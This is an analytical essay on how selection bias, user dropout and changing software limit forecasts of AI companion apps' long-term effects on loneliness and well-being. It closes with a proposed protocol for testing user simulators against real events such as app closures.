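Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend on the definition. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 4% of Americans used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support (The Next Web, 2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* puts the share of "AI companion users" at 27% of American adults who use the internet, but according to Newsday, that category includes people looking for entertainment or relationship advice. Young people are overrepresented on either definition. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) finds that adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to get emotional support from chatbots.

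Loneliness also seems to affect who starts using AI companions. In the year-long study of four Western countries, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, people who felt less socially connected later increased their use of social chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues describe typical Replika users as people who, for example, have few offline friends, live in small towns or are going through an event such as a death in the family.

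A simulator that made every new user lonely and single would be wrong. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with less human support were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but single users were slightly less likely than others to name companionship as their motive. Some people don't set out to find a companion. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed posts from a Reddit forum for people in relationships with AI. Of these posts, 10.2% described a relationship that had grown unintentionally out of practical use, and only 6.5% described deliberately looking for one.

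If lonelier people are more likely to start using AI companions, comparing users with non-users will make companions look harmful even if they have no effect. Comparing users with their own past can have the opposite bias. Suppose a man whose loneliness is usually 2.2 on a four-point scale installs an app just after a breakup, when it is 3.2. Six months later it has fallen to 2.5. Most people feel better six months after a breakup, so the app would seem to have helped a great deal even if it had no effect.

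The 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano removes this problem by randomly assigning participants to use Replika or play word games. Of the 28 people who dropped out, about 12 were in the Replika group and 16 in the word-game group, so dropping out probably did little to unbalance the groups.

A trial like this estimates the average effect on everyone assigned to the app, though, and people who would have sought it out may respond differently. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a further analysis of the trial that gives some support for this. Participants who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with people. The trial didn't randomise how much connection people wanted, so this evidence is only suggestive. If people who seek out the app do respond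 differently, the trial's average effect of zero could be a poor forecast for those who install Replika by choice.

### Who is still there years later

Companies rarely publish how many users leave, and most of the available figures come from businesses with an interest in the subject. *Retention Benchmarks for AI Companion Apps*, an industry blog post from Kapex, claims that most companion apps lose 60–70% of their users within a week. DatingNews, citing research by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reports that dating apps keep new users better than AI companions do. People who keep using a companion app may not be talking to the companion. According to Deconstructor of Fun's *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed*, 41% of the monthly active players of the companion app Bside never opened its chat in July.

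There is less evidence on what happens after the first month. Localogy's *AI Apps Have 30% Higher User Churn Than Non-AI Apps* describes data from RevenueCat, which manages subscriptions for more than 75,000 developers. AI apps kept 21.1% of their annual subscribers, compared with 30.7% for other apps, according to daily.dev. The AI figure covers AI apps of every kind. In the Character.AI panel, 331 of the 439 people who returned after about a year, or 75%, were still using chatbots. But Zhang and colleagues had recruited only people with more than a month's use, so the panel excluded anyone who gave up in the first week.

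If the same share of users stayed every year, a 75% retention rate would leave 24% of them after five years, and a 21.1% rate would leave about 0.04%. Neither is a good forecast, because people who have stayed one year are usually more likely to stay another. But the gap between the two results shows how little we know about how rare five-year users are.

The number of active users doesn't show how many people stay. Caixin Global's *China’s AI Companions Struggle to Turn Intimacy Into Industry* (2025) reports that two leading Chinese apps, BagelBell and Xingye, each lost more than 12% of their monthly users in the year to June. A fall from 100 users to 88 could mean that 12 left and nobody joined, or that 60 left and 48 joined, which would leave far fewer long-term users.

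Why people leave matters more. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) finds that teenagers' most common reason for wanting to cut back on Character.AI was that they increasingly felt it had harmed their lives. If people like them leave, those who remain will look better off than the average person who started.

Other people leave because they are doing well. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) is based on interviews with 16 people who had romantic relationships with AI. Some relied on their companion less once they had finished their exams or become more socially active offline. Some of the teenagers also drifted away after they started seeing more people. The app may have helped these users, or at least not held them back, and a survey of current users would miss them.

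Companies can also drive users away with platform changes that alter their companions' personalities. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes users who abandoned their companions after such changes, including one who gave up on AI relationships altogether. The most attached users may feel these changes most, so those who remain could be either less attached or too attached to leave.

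Staying isn't a sign of benefit either. Kirk and colleagues' trial included a group who came to want the AI more while liking it less, and such people might stay for years without benefiting much. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had used Character.AI for longer also used it more intensively. Their use may have grown over time, or the light users may have left.

### An invented example

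In an invented example, 1,000 people start using a companion app. It lowers the well-being of 600 of them by 2 points each and raises that of the other 400 by 3 points each. After five years, 10% of the people it harmed and 50% of those it helped are still using it.

| | Harmed (−2 each) | Helped (+3 each) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Stayed | 60 | 200 | +1.85 |
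| Left | 540 | 200 | −0.65 |

The average for those who stayed is

(60 × −2 + 200 × 3) / 260 = 480 / 260 ≈ +1.85.

A researcher who studied only current users could measure the app's effect on each of them perfectly and conclude that it was very good for people, even though it did not, on average, benefit those who started using it.

Asking the people who stayed whether they are glad they started would be just as misleading. If everyone the app helped is glad and everyone it harmed is sorry, 77% of the people who stayed are glad, compared with 27% of those who left and 40% of all starters.

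The rates could also be reversed, with half of the harmed users staying because they have become dependent and 90% of the helped users leaving because they no longer need the app. The average effect on everyone who starts would still be 0, but it would be about −1.41 for those who stay and +0.73 for those who leave. Someone who knows only that long-term users are doing badly can't tell whether the app harms most people or mainly keeps the ones it harms.

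The example assumes that the same app helps some people and harms others, which seems realistic. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but other factors did, including neuroticism, social network size and problematic use. Their survey also reached only regular users, so it can't show how people who had stopped using the chatbots differed.

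### Who gets counted

Researchers reach only some of the people who stay. De Freitas and colleagues collected Replika posts from 3,784 users over two months in early 2023. Kahn (2023), in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, reports that the company claimed 2 million active users that July. If the total was similar in February, at most about 0.2% of active users posted during those two months.

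The same team's two surveys show how much the recruitment channel can matter. The researchers recruited participants for the first in Reddit forums about Replika and for the second through the company's official channels on Reddit and Discord. A third sample, in *Digital Companionship* (2025), consists of people who used Replika for more than three hours a week and were recruited through the survey site Prolific and on Facebook, Reddit and Discord.

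| Sample | People | Mean age | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, four Reddit forums | 101 | 30.8 | 23% |
| De Freitas and colleagues, official channels | 120 | 51.5 | 41.7% |
| *Digital Companionship*, Prolific and social media | 101 | 39.3 | 43% |

The first two samples differ by more than 20 years in average age, although both consist of Replika users who saw a link online and chose to answer. Chance can't explain the gap, because the standard deviation of age in the first sample was 7.3 years, so the usual 95% interval for its mean extends only about 1.4 years either side, from roughly 29 to 32. That interval accounts for random variation among people recruited through the same channel, but not for the choice of channel.

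It isn't clear which sample, if any, resembles Replika's users as a whole. De Freitas and colleagues tried to reduce the problem in the first survey by matching its demographics to those of an earlier study. This can correct for age and gender, but not for loyalty to Replika, which they acknowledge may be unusually high among people recruited from its communities. Someone who uses Replika for ten minutes before bed and never discusses it online could be missing from both surveys. Recruiting this way later became harder because moderators of the main Replika forums stopped researchers from posting studies there.

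A forum's purpose and rules also affect what people write. Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which describes itself as a restricted community and whose moderators want it to be supportive. They could collect only its 1,506 top-ranked posts, the ones that drew the most engagement. A language model classified 25.4% of these as reporting a clear net benefit to the writer's life and 3.0% as reporting a net harm. The researchers warn of selection bias. It probably favours reports of benefit here, because someone whose AI relationship went badly has less reason to join, and a post about it may attract fewer votes.

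The results of a survey of the general public were less one-sided. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports that 10% of 496 Americans thought chatbots had made them less lonely and 5% thought chatbots had made them lonelier. Another 45% reported no change, and 40% had never used a chatbot. Reports of benefit therefore outnumbered reports of harm by two to one, compared with more than eight to one on the forum. Some of this gap must come from the questions, since Verasight asked about loneliness and about any chatbot, while the forum posts were about life with an AI partner. But the forum also had few posts from people for whom a chatbot made no difference, the largest group in the survey.

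Other sources overrepresent harm. A researcher who collects posts by teenagers about relying too much on Character.AI will find few teenagers who use it happily for an hour a week. Events can also change who posts, as in February 2023, when traffic on the Replika forums quadrupled.

Forums also skew toward particular products. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 36.7% of posts mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI's systems and only 1.6% mentioned Replika, perhaps because Replika users have their own forums. A simulation of AI relationships based on these posts would mostly represent people who had fallen in love with a general-purpose assistant.

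### What the missing people could change

Worst-case bounds, a method developed by the economist Charles Manski, show how much the missing people could matter without any assumptions about them. The researcher first gives everyone missing the lowest possible score and then gives them all the highest. If a share p of people answered, with an average of m on a scale from L to U, the average for everyone lies between

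pm + (1 − p)L and pm + (1 − p)U.

The gap between the two is (1 − p)(U − L). In the Character.AI panel, 37.1% of people returned, so the gap covers 62.9% of any scale the researcher uses.

Participants who returned rated their life satisfaction at 4.41 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Depending on how the others would have answered, the average for all 1,182 original participants could be anywhere from 2.27 to 6.04. The group's average was 4.99 at the first survey, so without further assumptions we can't tell whether the group became more or less satisfied with their lives.

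For the share who had stopped using chatbots, the lower bound counts only the 108 people known to have stopped, and the upper bound adds all 743 who didn't return:

108 / 1,182 = 9.1% and (108 + 743) / 1,182 = 72.0%.

These bounds are wide, but whatever happened to the missing people, they rule out a forecast that 5% of the original group would stop. Forecasts of 15% and 60% are both within the bounds.

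The 743 missing people are unlikely to have all reported the lowest possible life satisfaction, so we can add an assumption and see how far the bounds narrow. If the missing people's average was within half a point of the returners', the average for everyone was between 4.10 and 4.72, and life satisfaction fell. That assumption may be too strong, because the people who didn't return seem to have started about half a point happier than those who did. But readers can see the assumption and try a different number. The Heckman correction gives a single, more precise answer, but its assumptions are much harder to judge.

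The bounds on the effect of Character.AI are wider still. Everyone in the panel used it, so their average life satisfaction without it could be anything from 1 to 7. The average effect could therefore be anywhere from 2.27 − 7 = −4.73 to 6.04 − 1 = +5.04 points. If all 743 people had returned, the range would narrow to 6 points but would still include zero.

### Forecasting only the selected group

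Researchers can answer much of this objection by asking a simulator to forecast only the people in the data, not everyone who might use a companion. If the data come from 439 Character.AI users who took two surveys, the simulator should forecast those 439. The comparison is fair even if they don't represent anyone else, just as a pollster can be right or wrong about how one newspaper's readers will vote even if those readers are unlike the rest of the country.

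This seems right about accuracy. Selection bias is a reason to be careful about what a test implies, but it doesn't make the test worthless. The reply is strongest when the researcher has a list of particular people and knows what each was like at the start.

It works less well when membership of the group depends on something that happens later. In 2026, nobody can know which new users will still have a companion in 2031. A researcher testing a simulator on past data does know who stayed, and including that in the simulator's input reveals something about the outcome. In the invented example, a randomly chosen starter has a 40% chance of being helped, but someone known to have stayed has a 77% chance. A simulator that predicts well with this information could predict badly without it. To forecast for new users, it also has to predict who will stay.

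The way researchers recruited people is also difficult to simulate. It is much harder to tell a model what made a user follow Replika's official Discord channel and answer a survey there than to tell it that she is 51. The two Replika surveys offer a small test of this. In the first, 37% of participants saw their Replika as their partner, compared with 49% in the second. A simulator told only that someone uses Replika would give the same figure for both groups. However, the samples are small enough that chance could just about produce this difference, so missing it wouldn't be a serious failure.

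The larger problem is what a pass would imply for people outside the group. Suppose a simulator correctly forecasts an average effect of +1.85 for the 260 people who stay in the invented example, but wrongly assumes that the app has no effect on the 740 who leave. It would put the average effect on starters at

0.26 × 1.85 + 0.74 × 0 ≈ +0.48

when the true figure is 0. No test on current users could reveal this error, and somebody deciding whether to install the app would get the wrong advice.

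Long-term users are a better guide for someone who has had a companion for three years and is wondering whether to keep it, because she too has stayed past the point where most people leave. But since they all continued, they cannot show her what would happen if she stopped.

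## From the companions of the past to those of the future

Replika's software has changed almost completely since the earliest users had it, so someone who installs it in late 2026 gets a very different companion. Even if researchers had followed every early user, including those who left, they would only know how people fared with the old software. To forecast the new user's next five years, they need a reason to think that those results apply to the current software.

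### What changed inside Replika

The early Replika app generated few of its own replies. Scripts and retrieval models, which pick from stored replies, once made up 90% of the product, according to the outline of The Cognitive Revolution's 2023 interview with Kuyda, *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*. Luka tested OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, then began moving at the end of that year to its own model with 774 million parameters, less than 1% of GPT-3's size, according to Time.Graphics, a timeline website that cites Luka's slides. The survey by Maples and colleagues has "GPT3-enabled chatbots" in its title, but if this timeline is right, many of the students who answered in late 2021 were probably talking to the much smaller model.

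Luka later offered a larger, optional model. Replika's *Introducing Advanced AI mode* describes it as having "dozens of billions of parameters", better memory and the ability to process longer conversations. Subscribers got a limited number of messages with it and could buy more. Time.Graphics' *Memory Updates and Personality Settings* dates this mode to early 2023. In June 2026, Replika advertised its "biggest update since 2017" on Apple's App Store.

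| When | Change |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Launch, with mostly scripted or stored replies |
| 2020 | GPT-3 in testing, then the start of a move to a much smaller model |
| February and March 2023 | Luka removes erotic roleplay, then restores it for older accounts |
| Early 2023 | Optional larger model with longer context |
| Late 2024 | New memory features and personality settings |
| By June 2026 | Better memory, check-ins that the companion starts, voice and video calls, internet access, links to other apps, and an 18+ rating |

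The table leaves out smaller changes. Replika says it monitors the model's behaviour and intervenes when necessary, which could alter a companion without any announcement. Users also did not all have the same version at the same time. Kuyda said in an interview with Conceivable that the original, very limited model was still available in the app and that many users wanted to stay with it.

Suppose two people each used Replika for five years, one from November 2017 to November 2022 and the other from October 2021 to October 2026. The first began with stored replies and left before the filter on erotic roleplay. The second began with a small model, went through the removal and return of erotic roleplay, and ended with a companion that could start conversations and make video calls. An average of their outcomes would not describe either person's relationship with Replika.

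New versions weren't always better for users. One App Store reviewer who had bought Replika four years earlier complained that the companion was worse than a year before, agreeing with everything and censoring intimate conversations. The reviewer later added that Replika had "evolved considerably" and that conversations were more fluid. Another reviewer praised the depth of the conversations but wrote that the companion forgot things they had just discussed and offered breakfast at four in the afternoon.

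The assumption that fails here is what *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* calls causal consistency. Under this assumption, the outcome we observe in someone who had a treatment is the outcome that person would have if we assigned them that treatment. The paper's example is "starting breastfeeding", which could mean three months of breast milk alone or a few weeks supplemented with formula. Y(1), the outcome after five years with a companion, is similarly ambiguous until a researcher specifies which companion.

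### Which changes past users can inform

Replika's fluency, memory and initiative have all changed, and its past users tell us most about fluency. People formed attachments to Replika when its replies were clumsy, so a forecast that only a highly fluent chatbot can produce attachment is wrong.

Early users' experiences are less informative about the effects of long-term memory. In the same interview with Conceivable, Kuyda said that nobody had yet built a companion that knew its user deeply and had long-term memory and shared experiences. Early users could tell Replika things for five years, but it couldn't draw on all five years of conversation. A companion that could might be more comforting and harder to leave.

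Whether the companion can start a conversation could matter just as much. Someone getting over a breakup may gradually stop opening a companion app without ever deciding to end the relationship. The 2026 version of Replika can message users first. If its messages bring that person back every few days, the old records of how quickly people lost interest will be a poor guide to how long people keep using the app.

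The users are changing too. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports that Replika had more than ten million registered users by 2023, and that about 40% described their AI as a romantic partner or spouse. Even so, early users were a small and unusual part of the population. If companions become as common as social media, most of their users will be people who would never have installed Replika in 2018. Past data can help account for this change if they include enough of each kind of user.

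Past users can tell us least about changes in society. When Butterworth lost part of his Replika in 2023, he couldn't tell anyone around him that he was grieving. Pang and colleagues studied a Chinese-language community where people swap instructions for building AI partners and celebrate relationship milestones. The community grew after early 2024, when a woman known as Lisa posted about her relationship with a ChatGPT persona and drew more than ten million views. Acceptance like this could remove the harm that comes from secrecy, but also the embarrassment that kept some people from talking to a companion all evening.

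AI companions can affect people who don't use them. If a man's four close friends each start spending two evenings a week with an AI, he may have fewer people to call, even if he never installs the app himself. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* observes that donated livers vary in quality, while going without a transplant has only one version. Going without an AI companion has more than one version, because it depends on how many other people have one. In 2018 most people didn't, but by 2031 that may have changed. The outcome without a companion, Y(0), may therefore change along with the outcome with one, Y(1), and the records of early users contain almost nothing about this.

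### Reweighting the old results

Who stays and who answers surveys affects inferences from a sample to the population it came from. *Transporting* uses the term "transportability" for applying results to a different population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give conditions under which this works. In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, they can take the effect in each age group in Los Angeles and average these effects, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population.

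For companions, the formula is

new average effect = sum over groups of (effect in the group × group's share of new users).

Suppose that among past users 70% were isolated and 30% had many friends. Over five years, the companion reduced loneliness by 0.3 points in the isolated group and raised it by 0.1 in the other. The average effect was

0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.1 = −0.18.

If only 20% of new users are isolated, the forecast becomes

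0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.02.

The companion's effect on each kind of person is unchanged, but the mix of users has changed, so it now slightly harms its average user instead of helping them. A researcher who applied the old average to the new users would wrongly predict a benefit.

The formula is valid only if the effects within each group stay the same. If a companion with better memory raises loneliness among people with many friends by 0.3 points, the new average is +0.18, and reweighting the old data would not reveal it. Pearl and Bareinboim's method requires researchers to state this assumption in a diagram, with an extra arrow pointing to each variable whose causes may differ between the two populations. An arrow to age is harmless here because the reweighting corrects for age differences. An arrow to the outcome itself means that the same person might respond differently, and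 this formula no longer works. We should probably draw that arrow for a companion that remembers years of conversation and starts conversations itself.

The choice of groups matters too. In the second example, the researchers don't know anyone's age, so they use language skills as a stand-in. New Yorkers may be older or younger than Angelenos with the same skills, so the effect at a given skill level may differ between the cities even if age works the same way in both. Sorting companion users by whether they confide in a chatbot carries the same risk. Confiding in one may have been a sign of severe isolation in 2018, but by 2026 plenty of sociable people do it, so an effect estimated among people who confided in 2018 would be wrong for those who do in 2026.

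The formula also can't cover groups with no past users, even if the researcher knows their share of the new population, because there is no estimated effect to reweight. Pearl and Bareinboim's example starts from a randomised trial, but nobody has run a five-year trial of Replika, so the group effects would have to come from observational data, with all the weaknesses already described. The formula makes the assumptions clear, but for now it can't turn early users' experiences into a reliable forecast of effects.

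### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A researcher could instead run a short trial of the new companion and use data from past users only to link early results to late ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *The Surrogate Index*. It requires an experiment that records the treatment and some early outcomes, and older records that include both early and late outcomes. The surrogate index is the late outcome predicted from the older records for someone with particular early outcomes and background characteristics. The estimated long-term effect is the difference the treatment makes to this prediction.

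Suppose records of past companion users give the following rule, leaving out the constant:

loneliness at five years = 0.5 × (loneliness at six months) − 0.08 × (weekly hours with people at six months).

A six-month trial finds that a new companion lowers loneliness by 0.10 points and reduces time with people by one hour a week. The predicted effect at five years is

0.5 × (−0.10) − 0.08 × (−1) = +0.03.

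The companion makes people less lonely at six months, but the lost hour later more than cancels this benefit. A researcher who looked only at early loneliness would have missed the later effect.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results from four places. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and used data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to link early outcomes to late ones. With the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, they estimated long-term effects close to Riverside's actual ones, and the standard errors for employment were 35% smaller.

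This result is impressive, but it depends on three assumptions. The first is that, once the researcher has adjusted for what is known about people, their own characteristics don't determine who gets the treatment. A randomised trial easily satisfies this. The second, surrogacy, is that the whole long-term effect passes through the early outcomes. The third, comparability, is that people with the same early outcomes and background have the same late outcomes, on average, in both sets of data.

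A new companion could easily violate surrogacy. A companion with a long memory has little shared history to draw on after six months, but after four years that history may include the user's family quarrels, health problems and private jokes, and leaving may feel much harder. If that keeps someone at home in the fifth year, the effect won't have passed through anything a researcher measured at six months.

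Users of old and new companions may not be comparable even if their early results look identical. Perhaps people who felt less lonely after six months with the old Replika grew tired of its forgetfulness and went back to their friends. People who feel equally good after six months with its successor may not have that reason to go back. A forecast based on the old records would then wrongly predict that they will.

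*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case called the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), the simplest method technology companies use to estimate long-run effects is an "autosurrogate", which takes the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect on the same metric. A companion company that used one would implicitly assume that an extra ten minutes of chat in the first week predicts the same long-run change in chat time in every version of the app.

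Using an early measure as a target can also change what it predicts. Pearl and Bareinboim describe drug makers rushing to sell cholesterol-lowering products after cholesterol is found to predict heart disease. If regulators started judging companions by users' loneliness at six months, companies would have a reason to optimise for the questionnaire. Daily reassurance might improve the score without making users more likely to have a friend to call in year five.

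The method's record in other fields is mixed. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates of 18-month revenue became indistinguishable from the real results after the first month of data. But *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term*, which applies the method to nine long-running trials in development economics, finds that it underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. An error of that size matters here because the link between intensive use and well-being in the Character.AI panel was only −0.08. There was some evidence that the bias was smaller for simpler interventions, so it may be larger for something as complicated as a five-year relationship.

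Surrogacy can't be tested when the treatment is in one dataset and the late outcome is in the other. Athey and colleagues therefore want a "library" of early measures that have correctly predicted long-term effects in several studies. Replika's changes could help build one. If the same six-month measures predicted five-year outcomes for people who joined in 2018, 2020 and 2021, even though the models were different, we'd have more reason to trust those measures for people joining in 2026. Nobody appears to have the records needed to check this.

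### Four weeks with a new chatbot

*How AI Companionship Develops* comes closer to testing whether relationships carry over from one system to another. The researchers asked users of Replika and Character.AI to rate their own companion on 22 measures, including how human it seemed, how much they told it and how attached they were. Then 110 of these users chatted once a week for four weeks with Study Bot, a plain text chatbot running on GPT-4.1, and rated it on the same measures. From the second week, Study Bot could draw on earlier sessions.

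The researchers call it generic and "design-agnostic", but its instructions described it as an AI companion that listened to people's stories. But it had no avatar or personality of its own, so it was still much plainer than the products these people normally used.

According to the abstract, perceptions of the new chatbot "significantly converged" to those of people's own companions by week 3, but the weekly comparisons are less clear-cut. Each gap in the table shows how many points higher people rated their own companion than Study Bot.

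| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures with a significant difference (of 22) | 8 | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Gap in attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Gap in relationship intensity | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

People at first rated Study Bot much like their own companion, then rated it less favorably in week 2, and later partly returned to their first ratings. The gaps had started to narrow in week 3, but most were still significant. By week 4, slightly more measures differed than in week 1, even though the sample had shrunk to 84, which made differences harder to detect. Dropout could also explain some of the recovery, since the researchers report that people less engaged with Study Bot were more likely to leave the study.

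The study also projects that ratings of the two chatbots would soon become identical. The projection comes from fitting a U-shaped curve to four weekly measurements, and such a curve keeps rising after the gap has closed. On the measure of whether the chatbot feels like a friend, the curve would put Study Bot more than six points above people's own companions by week 10, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.

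The evidence for carry-over is better. People's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of Study Bot on every measure, and the similarity was already there in week 1, before they could have built much of a relationship with it. They seem to have brought expectations and habits from one chatbot to the next. Some of the similarity may just reflect a tendency to rate everything high or low. The study had no group of people who had never had an AI companion, which would have helped to show how much prior experience mattered.

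The carryover also seems to have been incomplete. After four weeks, people still felt that their own companion was more unique and irreplaceable, confided in it more deeply, and expected to miss it more. This fits the accounts of Doubao users who rebuilt a companion elsewhere and felt it wasn't the same one. People can bring the habit of confiding to a new system even when the relationship doesn't carry over.

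The study supports a fairly narrow conclusion for forecasting. A person who already has a companion will probably approach a new one in a similar way, so a simulator should take that history into account. But Replika and Character.AI already ran on modern language models in 2025, so moving from them to GPT-4.1 was a smaller step than moving from stored replies to a companion that makes video calls. The study covered only four conversations and didn't measure loneliness or time with friends. The researchers also warn that early reactions to a new design may reflect people's previous relationships rather than the design.

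### Stable mechanisms or new effects

One view is that new companions will affect people through the same mechanisms as old ones. People formed one-sided attachments long before language models existed. In 1956 Horton and Wohl described television viewers' relationships with performers, and in the 1960s users attributed understanding and empathy to ELIZA, a simple scripted chatbot. Replika's history fits this view well, since many people became attached to a model that was very small by current standards, and some preferred it to its successors. Displacement, which the Character.AI panel and the ChatGPT abstention experiment both suggest, may depend even less on the technology, because any chatbot can take up time that people would otherwise spend with friends.

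The opposing view is that more capable systems will have effects that past users never experienced. Pang and colleagues write that generative AI has "dramatically amplified" people's old tendency to treat computers as social beings. They interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and propose an "AI amplifier effect", in which the AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. A Microsoft essay on AI friends calls the GPT versions of the time "not close to acceptable" as friends and predicts a viable AI friend within a few years. If that's right, early Replika users never had the kind of companion we are trying to forecast.

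If newer companions amplify the effects of older ones, long-term averages could be misleading. Suppose an old companion lowered loneliness by 0.2 points for half its users and raised it by 0.2 for the other half, and a new one triples both effects. The average change is zero for both companions, but the new one leaves many more people seriously lonelier. The interviews can't establish that this amplification happens, because everyone interviewed came from one Chinese-language community and was still in the relationship, and the study had no comparison group using an older system.

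The argument from stable mechanisms is convincing about whether people will become attached to new companions and grieve their loss. It is much weaker about how strong the attachment and grief will be and how long they will last, because the same mechanism can operate well outside the range anyone has observed. Half an hour of typing to a chatbot can displace at most half an hour of company, but a companion that talks during the commute, while its user cooks and before bed could displace far more. If hardly any early users spent five hours a day with Replika, researchers can't learn the effects of such heavy use from their records.

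A more capable companion might even reverse the displacement found so far. On its 2026 App Store page, Replika says it will nudge users to "reconnect with that friend" and take a walk instead of scrolling. Nobody seems to have tested this advertising claim independently. But a companion that remembered the friend's name and mentioned her at the right moment could encourage contact in a way the old scripts couldn't, and a forecast that extended the past trend would miss that.

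Comparing people who joined Replika before and after a change of model might help decide between the two views, if researchers had measured both groups the same way. If the groups were similarly attached after similar amounts of use, that would favour stable mechanisms. Comparing people who kept the original model with people who switched would be less useful, since those who kept it presumably liked it more to begin with.

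## How to test a simulator on these cases

Results from old companions may not carry over to new ones, but researchers can still use them to test whether a simulator forecasts people's reactions accurately. Withdrawals suit this best, because each has a date and users react within weeks rather than years. In a fair test, the researcher commits to a precise forecast, keeps the outcome away from the simulator, and compares the simulator's accuracy with that of simpler forecasting methods.

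### Making the forecast

Suppose a companion app announces that it will close in a month. "Will users be distressed?" is too vague to score, so the researcher first chooses an exact quantity. One option is the average change in loneliness on a four-point scale among adults who had used the app for more than a year, minus the change among similar users of an app that stayed open. Both changes would be measured from the last survey before the announcement to eight weeks after the closure. Using six months instead of eight weeks, or all users instead of long-term users, could change the answer, so the researcher has to make these choices before seeing the results.

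The researcher then builds one simulated user for each real person in the survey, using only data from before the announcement, such as earlier survey answers, records of use and, with consent, past conversations. Real conversations are probably better than simulated ones for this purpose. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which GPT-4's rating for human-likeness fell from 51% after three turns to 13.3% after twenty.

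The same date limit applies to any data the researcher uses to adjust the simulator. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), which simulates how populations respond to policies, reports an average error of 78.32 with the model's raw probabilities and 25.75 with calibration, so calibration removed about two-thirds of the error. If a researcher calibrated a simulator on Replika posts from February 2023 and then "forecast" February 2023, a good match would be little evidence that the simulator can forecast.

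Next, the researcher runs each simulated user twice, once with the closure and once without it. As in SOCIOVERSE2, the platform built by Zhang and colleagues, both runs should share everything up to the announcement. The researcher should repeat each pair of runs many times, since a language model can answer differently each time.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes a similar procedure alongside a human experiment, with random assignment in both. Here, the real users weren't randomly assigned to lose a companion, so users of the app that stayed open have to serve as the comparison group. The researcher should compare each simulated run with its matching real group, as well as comparing the simulated and real differences, because if the simulated users are 0.3 points too lonely in both runs, the errors cancel and the estimated effect looks right.

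Finally, the researcher registers the forecast in a public, time-stamped archive, along with the model version, prompts, number of runs and scoring rules. Otherwise, somebody could try ten prompts on a past event and publish the one that came closest. For an old event, the researcher can at least register a forecast of something nobody has measured yet, such as whether sadness on the Replika forums fell after Luka restored erotic roleplay in March 2023.

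### Scoring more than the direction

Simulated users can sound convincing but still react wrongly to an event. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) observes that researchers usually validate a simulated platform by checking that it reproduces known social patterns or real users' attitudes. The paper instead compares the simulated effect of an intervention with the results of a field experiment on people. A test on companion users should likewise compare the simulated effect of an event with its effect on real users.

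*Bias Cascade* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 30 classic social experiments that scores whether simulated effects go in the right direction. That is a reasonable minimum, but a simulator can get the direction right and the size badly wrong, as the simulated employees in Vaid and Whillans's study did. A test on companion users should cover at least these five properties:

| Property | How to score it | A failure it would reveal |
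|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sign of the average effect | Relief forecast where people were upset |
| Size | Forecast minus observed effect, in scale points | An effect three times too large |
| Time course | The same error at several dates | Grief that ends in a week instead of two months |
| Spread between people | Standard deviation of individual changes, and how well forecasts identify who changed most | Everyone mildly upset, nobody devastated |
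| Interval coverage | Share of outcomes inside the forecast intervals | Too much confidence |

About 90% of outcomes should fall inside a simulator's 90% intervals. But a simulator could achieve this by giving uselessly wide intervals, so the researcher should also penalise width. A standard way to do this is the interval score, where lower is better. For a 90% interval, it is

width + 20 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

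If the simulator's forecast interval for the rise in a user's loneliness is 0 to 0.4 points and the actual rise is 0.5, the score is 0.4 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.4. An interval from −0.2 to 0.8 would have scored 1.0. As with Ming's simulated lives, the variation between repeated runs is not enough to set these intervals. The size of the simulator's errors on earlier events is a better starting point.

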